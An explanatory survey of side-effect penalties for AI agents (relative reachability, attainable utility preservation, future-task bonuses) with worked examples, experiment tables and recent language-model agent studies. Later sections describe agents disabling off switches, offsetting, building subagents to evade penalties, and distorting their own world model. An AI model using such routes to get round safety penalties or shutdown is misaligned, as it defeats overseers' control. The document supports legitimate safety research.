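V_i(s) is the most discounted reward that any policy could collect from s under auxiliary reward i.

### What the measures have in common

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both value-difference measures, which have the form

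d(s; s′) = Σ w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

| Measure | What x ranges over | Weight w_x | f(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | All states | 1/\|S\| | max(d, 0) |
| Attainable utility | Auxiliary rewards | 1/n | \|d\| |

Unreachability also fits this formula if the only x is the baseline state s′. The value of x is then 1 in the baseline state and R(s; s′) in the current state s.

The choice of x determines how the penalty grows with the damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either intact or broken, and nothing else changes. Every broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so after k breakages the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. With one auxiliary reward per vase, which equals 1 if that vase is intact at the end, each breakage adds 0.01.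 Relative reachability therefore depends on the amount of damage, but with equal weights on all states it can become almost as insensitive to further damage as unreachability after a few breakages. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, since people care about some states much more than others.

The function f determines whether gains count as change. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give a reason to penalize an agent for becoming more capable. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators can achieve far more than it could in the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this agent. But a penalty on gains also discourages improvements that people want. Designers can choose f separately from x, so relative reachability can count gains and attainable utility can ignore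 them.

### A box in a three-by-three room

Suppose a box stands in the middle of a three-by-three room, with the agent directly below it. The agent can push the box but not pull it. To clear the middle square, the agent can push the box up against the top wall and leave it there, or then push it along the wall into the top-left corner.

A state is the box's square and the agent's square, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 states. The agent can reach all of them while the box is in the middle. Once the box is against the top wall, the agent can only slide it into one of the two top corners, which leaves 3 × 8 = 24 reachable states. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't move it, so only 8 remain. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore 48/72 ≈ 0.67 at the wall and 64/72 ≈ 0.89 in the corner. Unreachability is 1 in both cases because the agent can never return the box to the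 middle.

For attainable utility, suppose there are three auxiliary rewards. Each gives 1 the first time the box is in a particular square, discounted by 0.9 per step. At the start, the agent needs four steps to get the box into either top corner, so each corner reward has a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. After the first push, it needs three steps.

| Box's target square | Value at the start | Value with the box at the wall | Value with the box in the corner |
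|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-left corner | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Top-right corner | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0 |

The penalty at the wall is (1 + 0.07 + 0.07)/3 ≈ 0.38, and in the corner it is (1 + 0.34 + 0.66)/3 ≈ 0.67. Counting only losses would lower these to 0.33 and 0.55.

If putting the box in the corner earned an extra 0.1 of task reward, an agent with the unreachability penalty would put it there at β = 1. The other two penalties are 0.22 and 0.28 higher in the corner than at the wall, so an agent with either one would leave the box at the wall.

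### Testing the measures with different baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three measures on small grid worlds with three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted (inaction), and the state if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction). They also varied the discount and whether the penalty counted gains as well as losses. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds.

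In the Box environment, the agent pushes a box into a corner if it takes the shortest path to the goal, or into a recoverable position if it takes a slightly longer one. In Sushi, the agent walks past a conveyor belt that is carrying food to a diner. In Vase, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. In the last environment, it can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches the goal.

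| Environment | Unwanted behavior | Combinations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | Unreachability, with every baseline |
| Sushi | Taking the diner's food off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the starting state |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Most versions of every measure, with inaction |
| Off switch | Disabling the switch | Relative reachability and attainable utility that ignored gains, with inaction |

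The Box result matches the calculation above. Moving the box in either direction makes the starting state unreachable, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on its other side. Unreachability passed the Sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent could never return to the starting state there, so the penalty was always 1 and had no effect on its choices.

With the inaction baseline, only undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted relative reachability that ignored gains passed the Vase test every time. One version of attainable utility passed some of the time. But the agent with the unreachability penalty failed the Box test, and the agent with the relative reachability penalty disabled the off switch, so no penalty passed all four tests with this baseline. With the stepwise inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed the first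 three tests, but the team's implementation couldn't run that baseline in the off-switch environment.

Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 out of 1 on the Sushi test and 0.98 on Vase, so these tests mainly reveal bad behavior that a penalty introduces. It scored 0 on Box, so a good score there shows that a penalty can prevent damage. The researchers also chose β using a performance score that the agent never saw and that already included the side effects. Designers who had such a score could put the side effects in the reward.

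### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli turned the attainable-utility measure into a training method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted auxiliary reward i that the agent can collect if it takes action a in state s. The agent then trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − β · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

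where R is the task reward and β is the paper's λ. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose two auxiliary rewards have values of 10 and 8 if the agent does nothing, and 4 and 9 if it pushes a box. The changes add up to 6 + 1 = 7, and the denominator is 10 + 8 = 18. At β = 0.67, the paper's default, pushing the box reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 7/18 ≈ 0.26.

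The agent learns the auxiliary values and the value of R_AUP at the same time. After moving from s to a new state z, it updates each of them by

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + α[R_i(s, a) + γ max Q_i(z, b) − Q_i(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next action b. This is ordinary Q-learning, applied to several rewards at once. The team proves that the values converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

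Each auxiliary reward function in the experiments assigned a random number to every state, without reference to crates or people. Turner and colleagues argue that such rewards can still work because the values of different goals are correlated. A crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers forgot to specify. In the crate environment, about five random reward functions were enough for good performance.

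The team tested AUP and several variants in five grid worlds. The agent could get a crate stuck, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. In the table, "pass" means the best available outcome.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
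| AUP, planning ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The version without planning failed the off-switch test because it looks only one action ahead. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step that the agent stays on. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now changes this value by only 1. With the paper's discount of 0.996, the difference in value between staying on forever and being shut down is 250. To compare the two futures nine steps ahead, the planning version used a perfect model of the environment, which real agents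 rarely have.

Relative reachability failed two tests here, but it used the inaction baseline and ignored gains. The altered versions of AUP with those design choices failed the same tests. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices, so the table doesn't show that auxiliary rewards are better than states.

β also has a hard upper limit in these environments. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and makes the fraction in the penalty equal to 1. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal therefore receives 1 − β after the penalty, so it never finishes the task if β is above 1.

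### From dozens of states to billions

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, or 5,184 values even for the nine-square room. AUP needs only one set of values per auxiliary reward, so *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) could test it in SafeLife, where levels have billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced it, said both measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

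The agent's task is to create or remove certain cells, and its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns it can destroy along the way. The side-effect score is the Wasserstein distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have existed without the agent.

The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. This replaced random rewards for individual states, which would have been too hard to learn in such a large environment. The agent then spent a million steps learning the values of that reward, and in most tasks another 3.9 million training with the AUP penalty. The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

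| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Task reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells, easy | About 75% | About equal |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The benefit varied a lot between tasks, and the estimates are not very stable. In a separate set of runs on the first task, agents with the same settings had just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on.

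A simpler penalty counted how many cells differed from their starting values. With it, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the fourth task, where cells change on their own, the penalty usually prevented the agent from earning any reward.

Turner and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why AUP interferes less with ordinary work. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, their values under any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the discount of 0.97 used in SafeLife and k = 5, this bound is 4.7, compared with a maximum possible difference of 33. AUP therefore gives only a small penalty for pushing a crate that the agent can soon push back, whereas a penalty on changed cells is the same whether or not the push can be reversed.

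Other results are harder to explain. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, although more rewards had helped in the small grid worlds. The penalty weight also had a narrow useful range. Raising it from the default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

### Rewarding future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from a reason to care about change, rather than from an intuition about what counts as change, as the formulas above do. People may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, so the agent earns a bonus for each possible future task that it could still complete. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

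If the agent needs n steps to reach a goal, that goal is worth γⁿ. This alone would reward an agent for taking a diner's food, because the food would keep more future tasks possible. The researchers therefore limit each bonus to what the agent could have achieved from the baseline state. If it would need m steps from there, the bonus is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. It falls short of the baseline's own value by

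γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ) = max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0)

which is the term that relative reachability averages over states. In a deterministic environment, the two methods therefore give an agent the same incentives.

The experiments compared this bonus with a bonus for keeping the starting state reachable. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the vase test, the vase stands on the shortest path. In the coin tests, the agent has to collect coins without getting two or three boxes stuck.

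| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins, 2 boxes | Coins, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Starting state reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Same, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In this grid-world version of the omelette problem, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't return to the starting state however careful it is. The second agent lost its bonus when it collected the first coin, and then had no reason to protect the boxes.

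The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the values could handle them, but its agent still got about a third of the boxes stuck. The team made the bonus as strong as it could be while the agent still completed its task (or, with the network, earned 90% of the task reward). This is more realistic than the tuning in the 2018 experiments, because designers can do it without measuring side effects.

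### How far the measures have reached language-model agents

No one appears to have published a test of a language-model agent trained with relative reachability or the original AUP penalty. The number of states is one obstacle. A disk with 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, already has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a version of reachability that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, but designers would then have to define similarity, as they do for a Wasserstein penalty.

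AUP has a part in a recent theoretical proposal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. It has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. The fourth is a form of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole state:

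U₄ = −(1/k) Σ |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|

Here u_1 to u_k are auxiliary scores between 0 and 1, b is the agent's belief about the state before acting, and b′ is its belief afterward. The scores apply to the state itself, so the formula measures lost options only if someone includes a score for them, as Nayebi does for whether the off switch still works.

Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game with an off switch satisfies the shutdown requirements, and bounds the chance of failure over many rounds when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. The proof needs large gaps between the weights of the priorities. If the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact that matters is 0.01, the impact term must have more than 200 times the weight of the task. Such a penalty works almost like a prohibition, so an auxiliary score that depended on intact eggs would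 rule out the omelette again. Nayebi suggests that a language model could compute the AUP term from its internal representations, but doesn't test this and lists longer tasks with tools as an open problem.

The closest experiment keeps the form of the AUP penalty but changes what it measures. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from weaker models acting as overseers. The penalty on an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The system doesn't retrain the agent. It picks the action with the highest usefulness minus β times the penalty, and then adjusts β:

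new β = old β + η(loss − target)

The loss measures the harm the action did, the target is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is a step size. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below the target if the default action is always harmless and every other action has a positive penalty.

The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Sonnet's options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table shows averages over ten runs of one game.

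| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 ± 8.1 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 ± 12.9 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 ± 8.3 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 ± 7.6 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 ± 7.3 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about 40% with no visible loss of reward, while the strictest greatly reduced the reward. In a second experiment, on software-engineering tasks, the rate of unwanted outcomes also stayed close to the target, but the agent solved fewer tasks than it did without the penalty. The overseers judged whether each action looked acceptable, and no one calculated what the agent could still achieve after it. The results therefore support comparing actions with a cautious default, but they don't test attainable utility itself. The method also needs a reliable signal of harm after each step, which AUP was designed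 not to need.

Some systems use an idea similar to reachability and check whether an agent could undo an action before allowing it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) listed by hand which tool calls can reverse which others, such as canceling a booking. Their system looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed call, scores that sequence from 0 to 1, and blocks the proposed call if the score is below 0.8. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step gives the same result as several, as with unreachability.

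Kang and colleagues tested this with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models but fell for the two that had done best there without the check. In the shop, where customers often want changes that the system counts as hard to undo, reward fell for five of the six. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented, and they didn't measure that separately.

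Related work also checks reversibility mainly from outside the agent. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into reversibility classes and cites relative reachability as a precedent. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied the effects of language-model agents' actions mostly when evaluating the agents, and much less when training them.

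## How can an agent get around a reachability or attainable-utility penalty?

In grid-world experiments, agents have lowered these penalties by stopping changes that people caused and by undoing their own good results after collecting the reward. Both behaviors come from the choice of baseline. In theory, a more capable agent could also build a second agent whose abilities the penalty doesn't count.

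### Three baselines

With the starting-state baseline, the penalty covers every change since the agent began, including changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock in an example from Turner and colleagues. An agent can lower this penalty by preventing other people's changes, which researchers call interference. In the Sushi environment, the agent takes the food off the belt before the diner can eat it, because once the food is eaten, no state containing it is reachable.

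The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats the food in that baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But the comparison with the baseline continues after the agent has finished its task, so the agent can lower its penalty by undoing what it achieved, which researchers call offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. Each action therefore adds to the penalty once, and reversing it later doesn't reduce the penalty. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later. Just after the agent's action, the vase is intact and the agent could still save it, so reachability and attainable utility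 have hardly changed. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. The penalty therefore misses damage that the agent could still prevent after its action but doesn't.

### The rescued vase, step by step

In the Vase environment, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt during a 20-step episode. For simplicity, suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 if the vase is intact at the end. Its attainable value is 1 while the agent can still keep the vase intact, and 0 once the vase has broken. If nobody touches the vase, it breaks on step 3. The agent takes the vase off the belt on step 1. On step 2, it either keeps the vase safe or puts it back. If it puts the vase back, the vase breaks on step 4.

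The last two rows of the table add inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The penalty compares the predicted outcome when the agent has taken its latest action with the outcome when it has not. All penalties in the table are shown before multiplying by β.

| Baseline | Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Each later step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
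| Starting state | Keep safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting state | Put back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Inaction | Keep safe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Inaction | Put back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise | Keep safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise | Put back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Keep safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Put back | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

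With the inaction baseline and β = 1, the agent scores 32 for keeping the vase safe and 49 for putting it back. Putting it back scores higher at every positive β, and above β = 50 the agent does best by never touching the vase. Agents in both Krakovna's and Turner's experiments put the vase back.

Undiscounted relative reachability that ignores gains avoids this problem. An agent that has rescued the vase could still put it back, so it hasn't lost access to any state and has no penalty to reduce. But with the inaction baseline, this version also let the agent disable its off switch.

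Under the plain stepwise baseline, the agent has no incentive to put the vase back and isn't penalized if it does. Rollouts fix this by penalizing the agent at step 2, when it sets up the breakage.

Rollouts require a model that can predict the future, and they must extend far enough ahead. Turner's version compares the two futures at a single later step, so it misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna's version compares them at every later step, with a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ on the comparison k steps ahead. Damage that begins K steps from now therefore gets a total weight of γᴷ. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.98 for a vase that breaks in two steps and 0.05 for one that breaks in 300, so an agent could reduce its penalty by choosing slower damage. The recursive formula that Krakovna's team used also assumes a deterministic environment.

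### When undoing an action is right

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) attributes offsetting to a gap in the task reward. Designers reward the agent for taking the vase off the belt because they want the vase to stay intact, but the reward doesn't include that goal.

Undoing an action can also be what people want. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the inaction baseline, the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. If the measure counts gains, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

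Krakovna's team has proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every step on which the task remains done. In the vase example, the designer could spread the reward of 50 over the 20 steps, giving 2.5 for each step that the vase is off the belt. The agent would then keep the vase safe at any β below about 2.8. At higher values it would leave the vase alone from the start.

Lindner and colleagues point out three problems with continuing to reward an agent after it finishes a task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to accept harmful side effects of the finished state. Some tasks have no finished state, because reward accumulates along the way. And the continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

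If rewards are infrequent, designers could instead restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. After the rescue, the baseline would be a world with the vase safely off the belt. The shopping agent would still benefit from closing the door, because it earns nothing until it reaches the shop. But if the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and is the same as the stepwise baseline.

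### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe, but a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline would not penalize the car for spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. A default such as "follow the road" would work better, but someone has to design it for each task. Lindner and colleagues consider safe defaults for continuous-control tasks an open problem.

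Small actions can also have large, unpredictable consequences. If moving around changes next month's weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. The agent then does nothing if β is large, but if β is small, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage, because it doesn't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. This problem is worse for a more capable agent, which can foresee more of these differences.

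Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, because coarse descriptions still include weather. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example in which an agent realizes that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. These examples are thought experiments, and the grid worlds had no such sensitivity to small actions.

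### What the measures count

With rollouts, attainable utility gave a penalty of 1 for saving the vase and another 1 for breaking it. The measure counts the size of a change regardless of whether it is good. Ignoring gains would remove the penalty for saving the vase, but Krakovna's and Turner's agents disabled their off switches when the penalty counted only losses. Designers could count gains only for selected auxiliary rewards, such as one for staying switched on, but they would have to know in advance which gains are dangerous.

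The penalty also depends on which auxiliary rewards or states it includes. If an agent pays someone to break a vase on another continent, and none of its auxiliary rewards depend on that vase, its attainable utility may not change. Relative reachability covers every state in principle, but Krakovna and colleagues expect practical versions to use a representative sample, which could leave out the states that involve the vase.

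Discounted reachability also accounts for how long a change takes to undo, but not how much undoing it costs. If the agent can replace a broken vase in one step by spending its owner's savings, the measure treats the breakage as almost fully reversible. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such costs.

The discount factor determines how strongly the penalty discourages ordinary movement. Moving one step further from a target lowers its attainable value by 10% at a discount of 0.9, but by only 0.4% at 0.996. In Turner's crate environment, low discounts therefore discouraged the agent from moving at all. The best discount was about 0.996. At discounts closer to 1, performance fell because the auxiliary values took longer to learn.

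Designers could choose β by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This worked in Turner's grid worlds. Naiff and Goel warn that this method assumes there is a range where the agent is both useful and safe, and that designers can tell when they have left it. Designers may not be able to tell, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

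### An agent that builds another agent

Attainable utility measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can therefore build a second agent, or subagent, to do what the penalty was supposed to prevent, while keeping its own abilities constant.

In Armstrong's grid world, the agent earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, and being close to it represents power that the designers want to limit. The agent starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable value is γ⁸. Under the inaction baseline, a penalty on gains applies whenever the agent gets closer than that. A short route to the blue button takes 9 moves but passes near the red one, so with a large β the agent takes a winding 28-move route instead.

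Three robot parts lie next to the agent. It can assemble them into a subagent that takes the short route while the agent stays where it is. The agent is still eight moves from the red button, so its attainable value doesn't change. If assembly takes five turns and γ = 0.95, the discounted task reward is 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, compared with 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24 for the winding route.

This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent and the subagent doesn't press the red button itself. If the agent could still order the subagent onto the button, giving that order would be the agent's fastest way to get the auxiliary reward, and its attainable value would rise. The subagent can have power that the agent couldn't acquire without a penalty, as long as it doesn't use that power to change the auxiliary rewards.

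The stepwise baseline is easier to evade. The agent programs the subagent to wait two turns and then do whatever the agent planned for it. Activating the subagent incurs no penalty, because at that moment the agent can still reach any button at least as quickly as before. From then on the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under this baseline, whatever the subagent does.

Penalties on losses are harder to evade under the inaction baseline. In another version of the grid world, the subagent can move only if the agent gives up its own legs. The agent then can't reach the red button, and its attainable value falls to 0 unless the subagent will still obey it. Armstrong summarizes the results below. The last row covers penalties on changes in the world itself, whoever causes them.

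| What the penalty covers | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Subagent evades it | Subagent mostly evades it |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Subagent evades it | Penalty holds |
| Changes in the world | Subagent evades it | Penalty holds |

Relative reachability usually counts only losses, so it is harder to get around than attainable utility. But Naiff and Goel add that a powerful enough agent could do a lot of damage while keeping every state reachable, so a penalty that allows gains in power can still fail.

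Armstrong's more general point is that the agent can restrict its own future actions without building anything. If it disabled its ability to turn, for example, it could walk past the red button without ever being able to reach it. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* calls this kind of preference time inconsistency, meaning that an agent would give up some reward now to limit its choices later. Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent could also persuade a person to act for it.

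Armstrong's argument is a thought experiment supported by mathematics. The agents in Krakovna's and Turner's grid worlds could move and push things but could not build another agent.

### Can a better penalty stop subagents?

An obvious repair is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but this requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong compares a subagent with a rolling boulder. Neither will press the red button, the subagent because of its programming and the boulder because of its momentum, so it isn't clear why the penalty should count what the subagent could have done but not what the boulder could have done.

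Inaction rollouts help with the stepwise baseline because they correctly predict what the subagent will do while the agent waits. The subagent then has to keep the agent's attainable values the same, as it would under the inaction baseline, but it can do anything else.

Another proposal adds an auxiliary reward for being in any state other than the one just before the subagent's creation. The world stays in that state if the agent waits but changes if it creates the subagent, so creating the subagent raises the penalty. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replies that this again requires knowing what counts as a subagent. The penalty for creating the subagent must also exceed the penalty for doing the task without it. If acting alone would incur a penalty of 0.1 on each of 28 steps, the total would be 2.8, so the agent would incur less by building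 a subagent for a single penalty of 1.

Penalizing changes in the world avoids the problem of defining a subagent. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. But someone has to choose features that reflect what people care about, and the approach relies on an inaction baseline, which brings back offsetting.

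### Using the task reward as the auxiliary reward

A different variant of AUP uses the agent's own task reward, R, as the only auxiliary reward. The reasoning is that an agent gains power in order to get more task reward, so a penalty on its ability to get that reward should remove the motive. Write V_R(s) for the most discounted task reward the agent can collect from state s, and Q_R(s, ∅) for the most it can collect if it first waits one step. The penalty is

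β · max(E[V_R(s_a)] − E[V_R(s_∅)], 0) / [V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)]

where s_a is the next state if the agent acts, and s_∅ is the next state if it waits. The numerator leaves out the immediate reward, so the agent can earn reward now without a penalty as long as it doesn't become better able to earn more later. The denominator is what the agent loses by waiting one step.

This prevents some tricks that hold an unrelated auxiliary value constant, but a subagent can still get around it. Suppose the agent programs the subagent to hold the agent still for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work immediately if construction finishes one turn late. The subagent starts the task at the same time either way, so continuing to build never looks like a gain over waiting. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever and incur no penalty.

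The penalty's denominator gives the agent another way around it. If waiting would make the agent lose a large, urgent reward, the denominator is large, so the penalty for gaining power at that moment is small. A tenfold increase in the loss from waiting cuts the penalty for the same gain in power to a tenth.

It may also be impossible to separate doing a task from becoming better at it. A factory manager can make paperclips without buying new machines, but it is less clear whether overtime, repairs or better steel count as increasing the factory's capacity. A penalty that covers all of these could stop the agent from doing anything useful.

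More seriously, the variant no longer protects things that don't affect the agent's task. Suppose the task is to design viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage the agent from reading biology textbooks, because reading them would make it better at the task, but it wouldn't discourage the agent from letting a virus escape. A penalty that used random auxiliary rewards might, because those rewards cover more of the world.

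The variant has had little testing. In the off-switch grid world, the agent left the switch alone only when β was above 0.125. The original one-step AUP required β above 1, at which point the agent could no longer gain by finishing its task. The lower threshold is an improvement, but the test didn't include subagents or side effects outside the task.

### Changing the prediction instead of the world

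All of these penalties depend on a prediction of what would happen without the agent's action. Naiff and Goel point out that if the agent makes this prediction itself, it can lower the penalty by changing its model of the world so that harmful actions appear to have little effect. They found little research on this problem. Krakovna's team used a perfect model of the environment to calculate the effects of doing nothing, and Turner's planning agents also had perfect models, so those experiments couldn't show whether an agent would learn to distort its model in this way.
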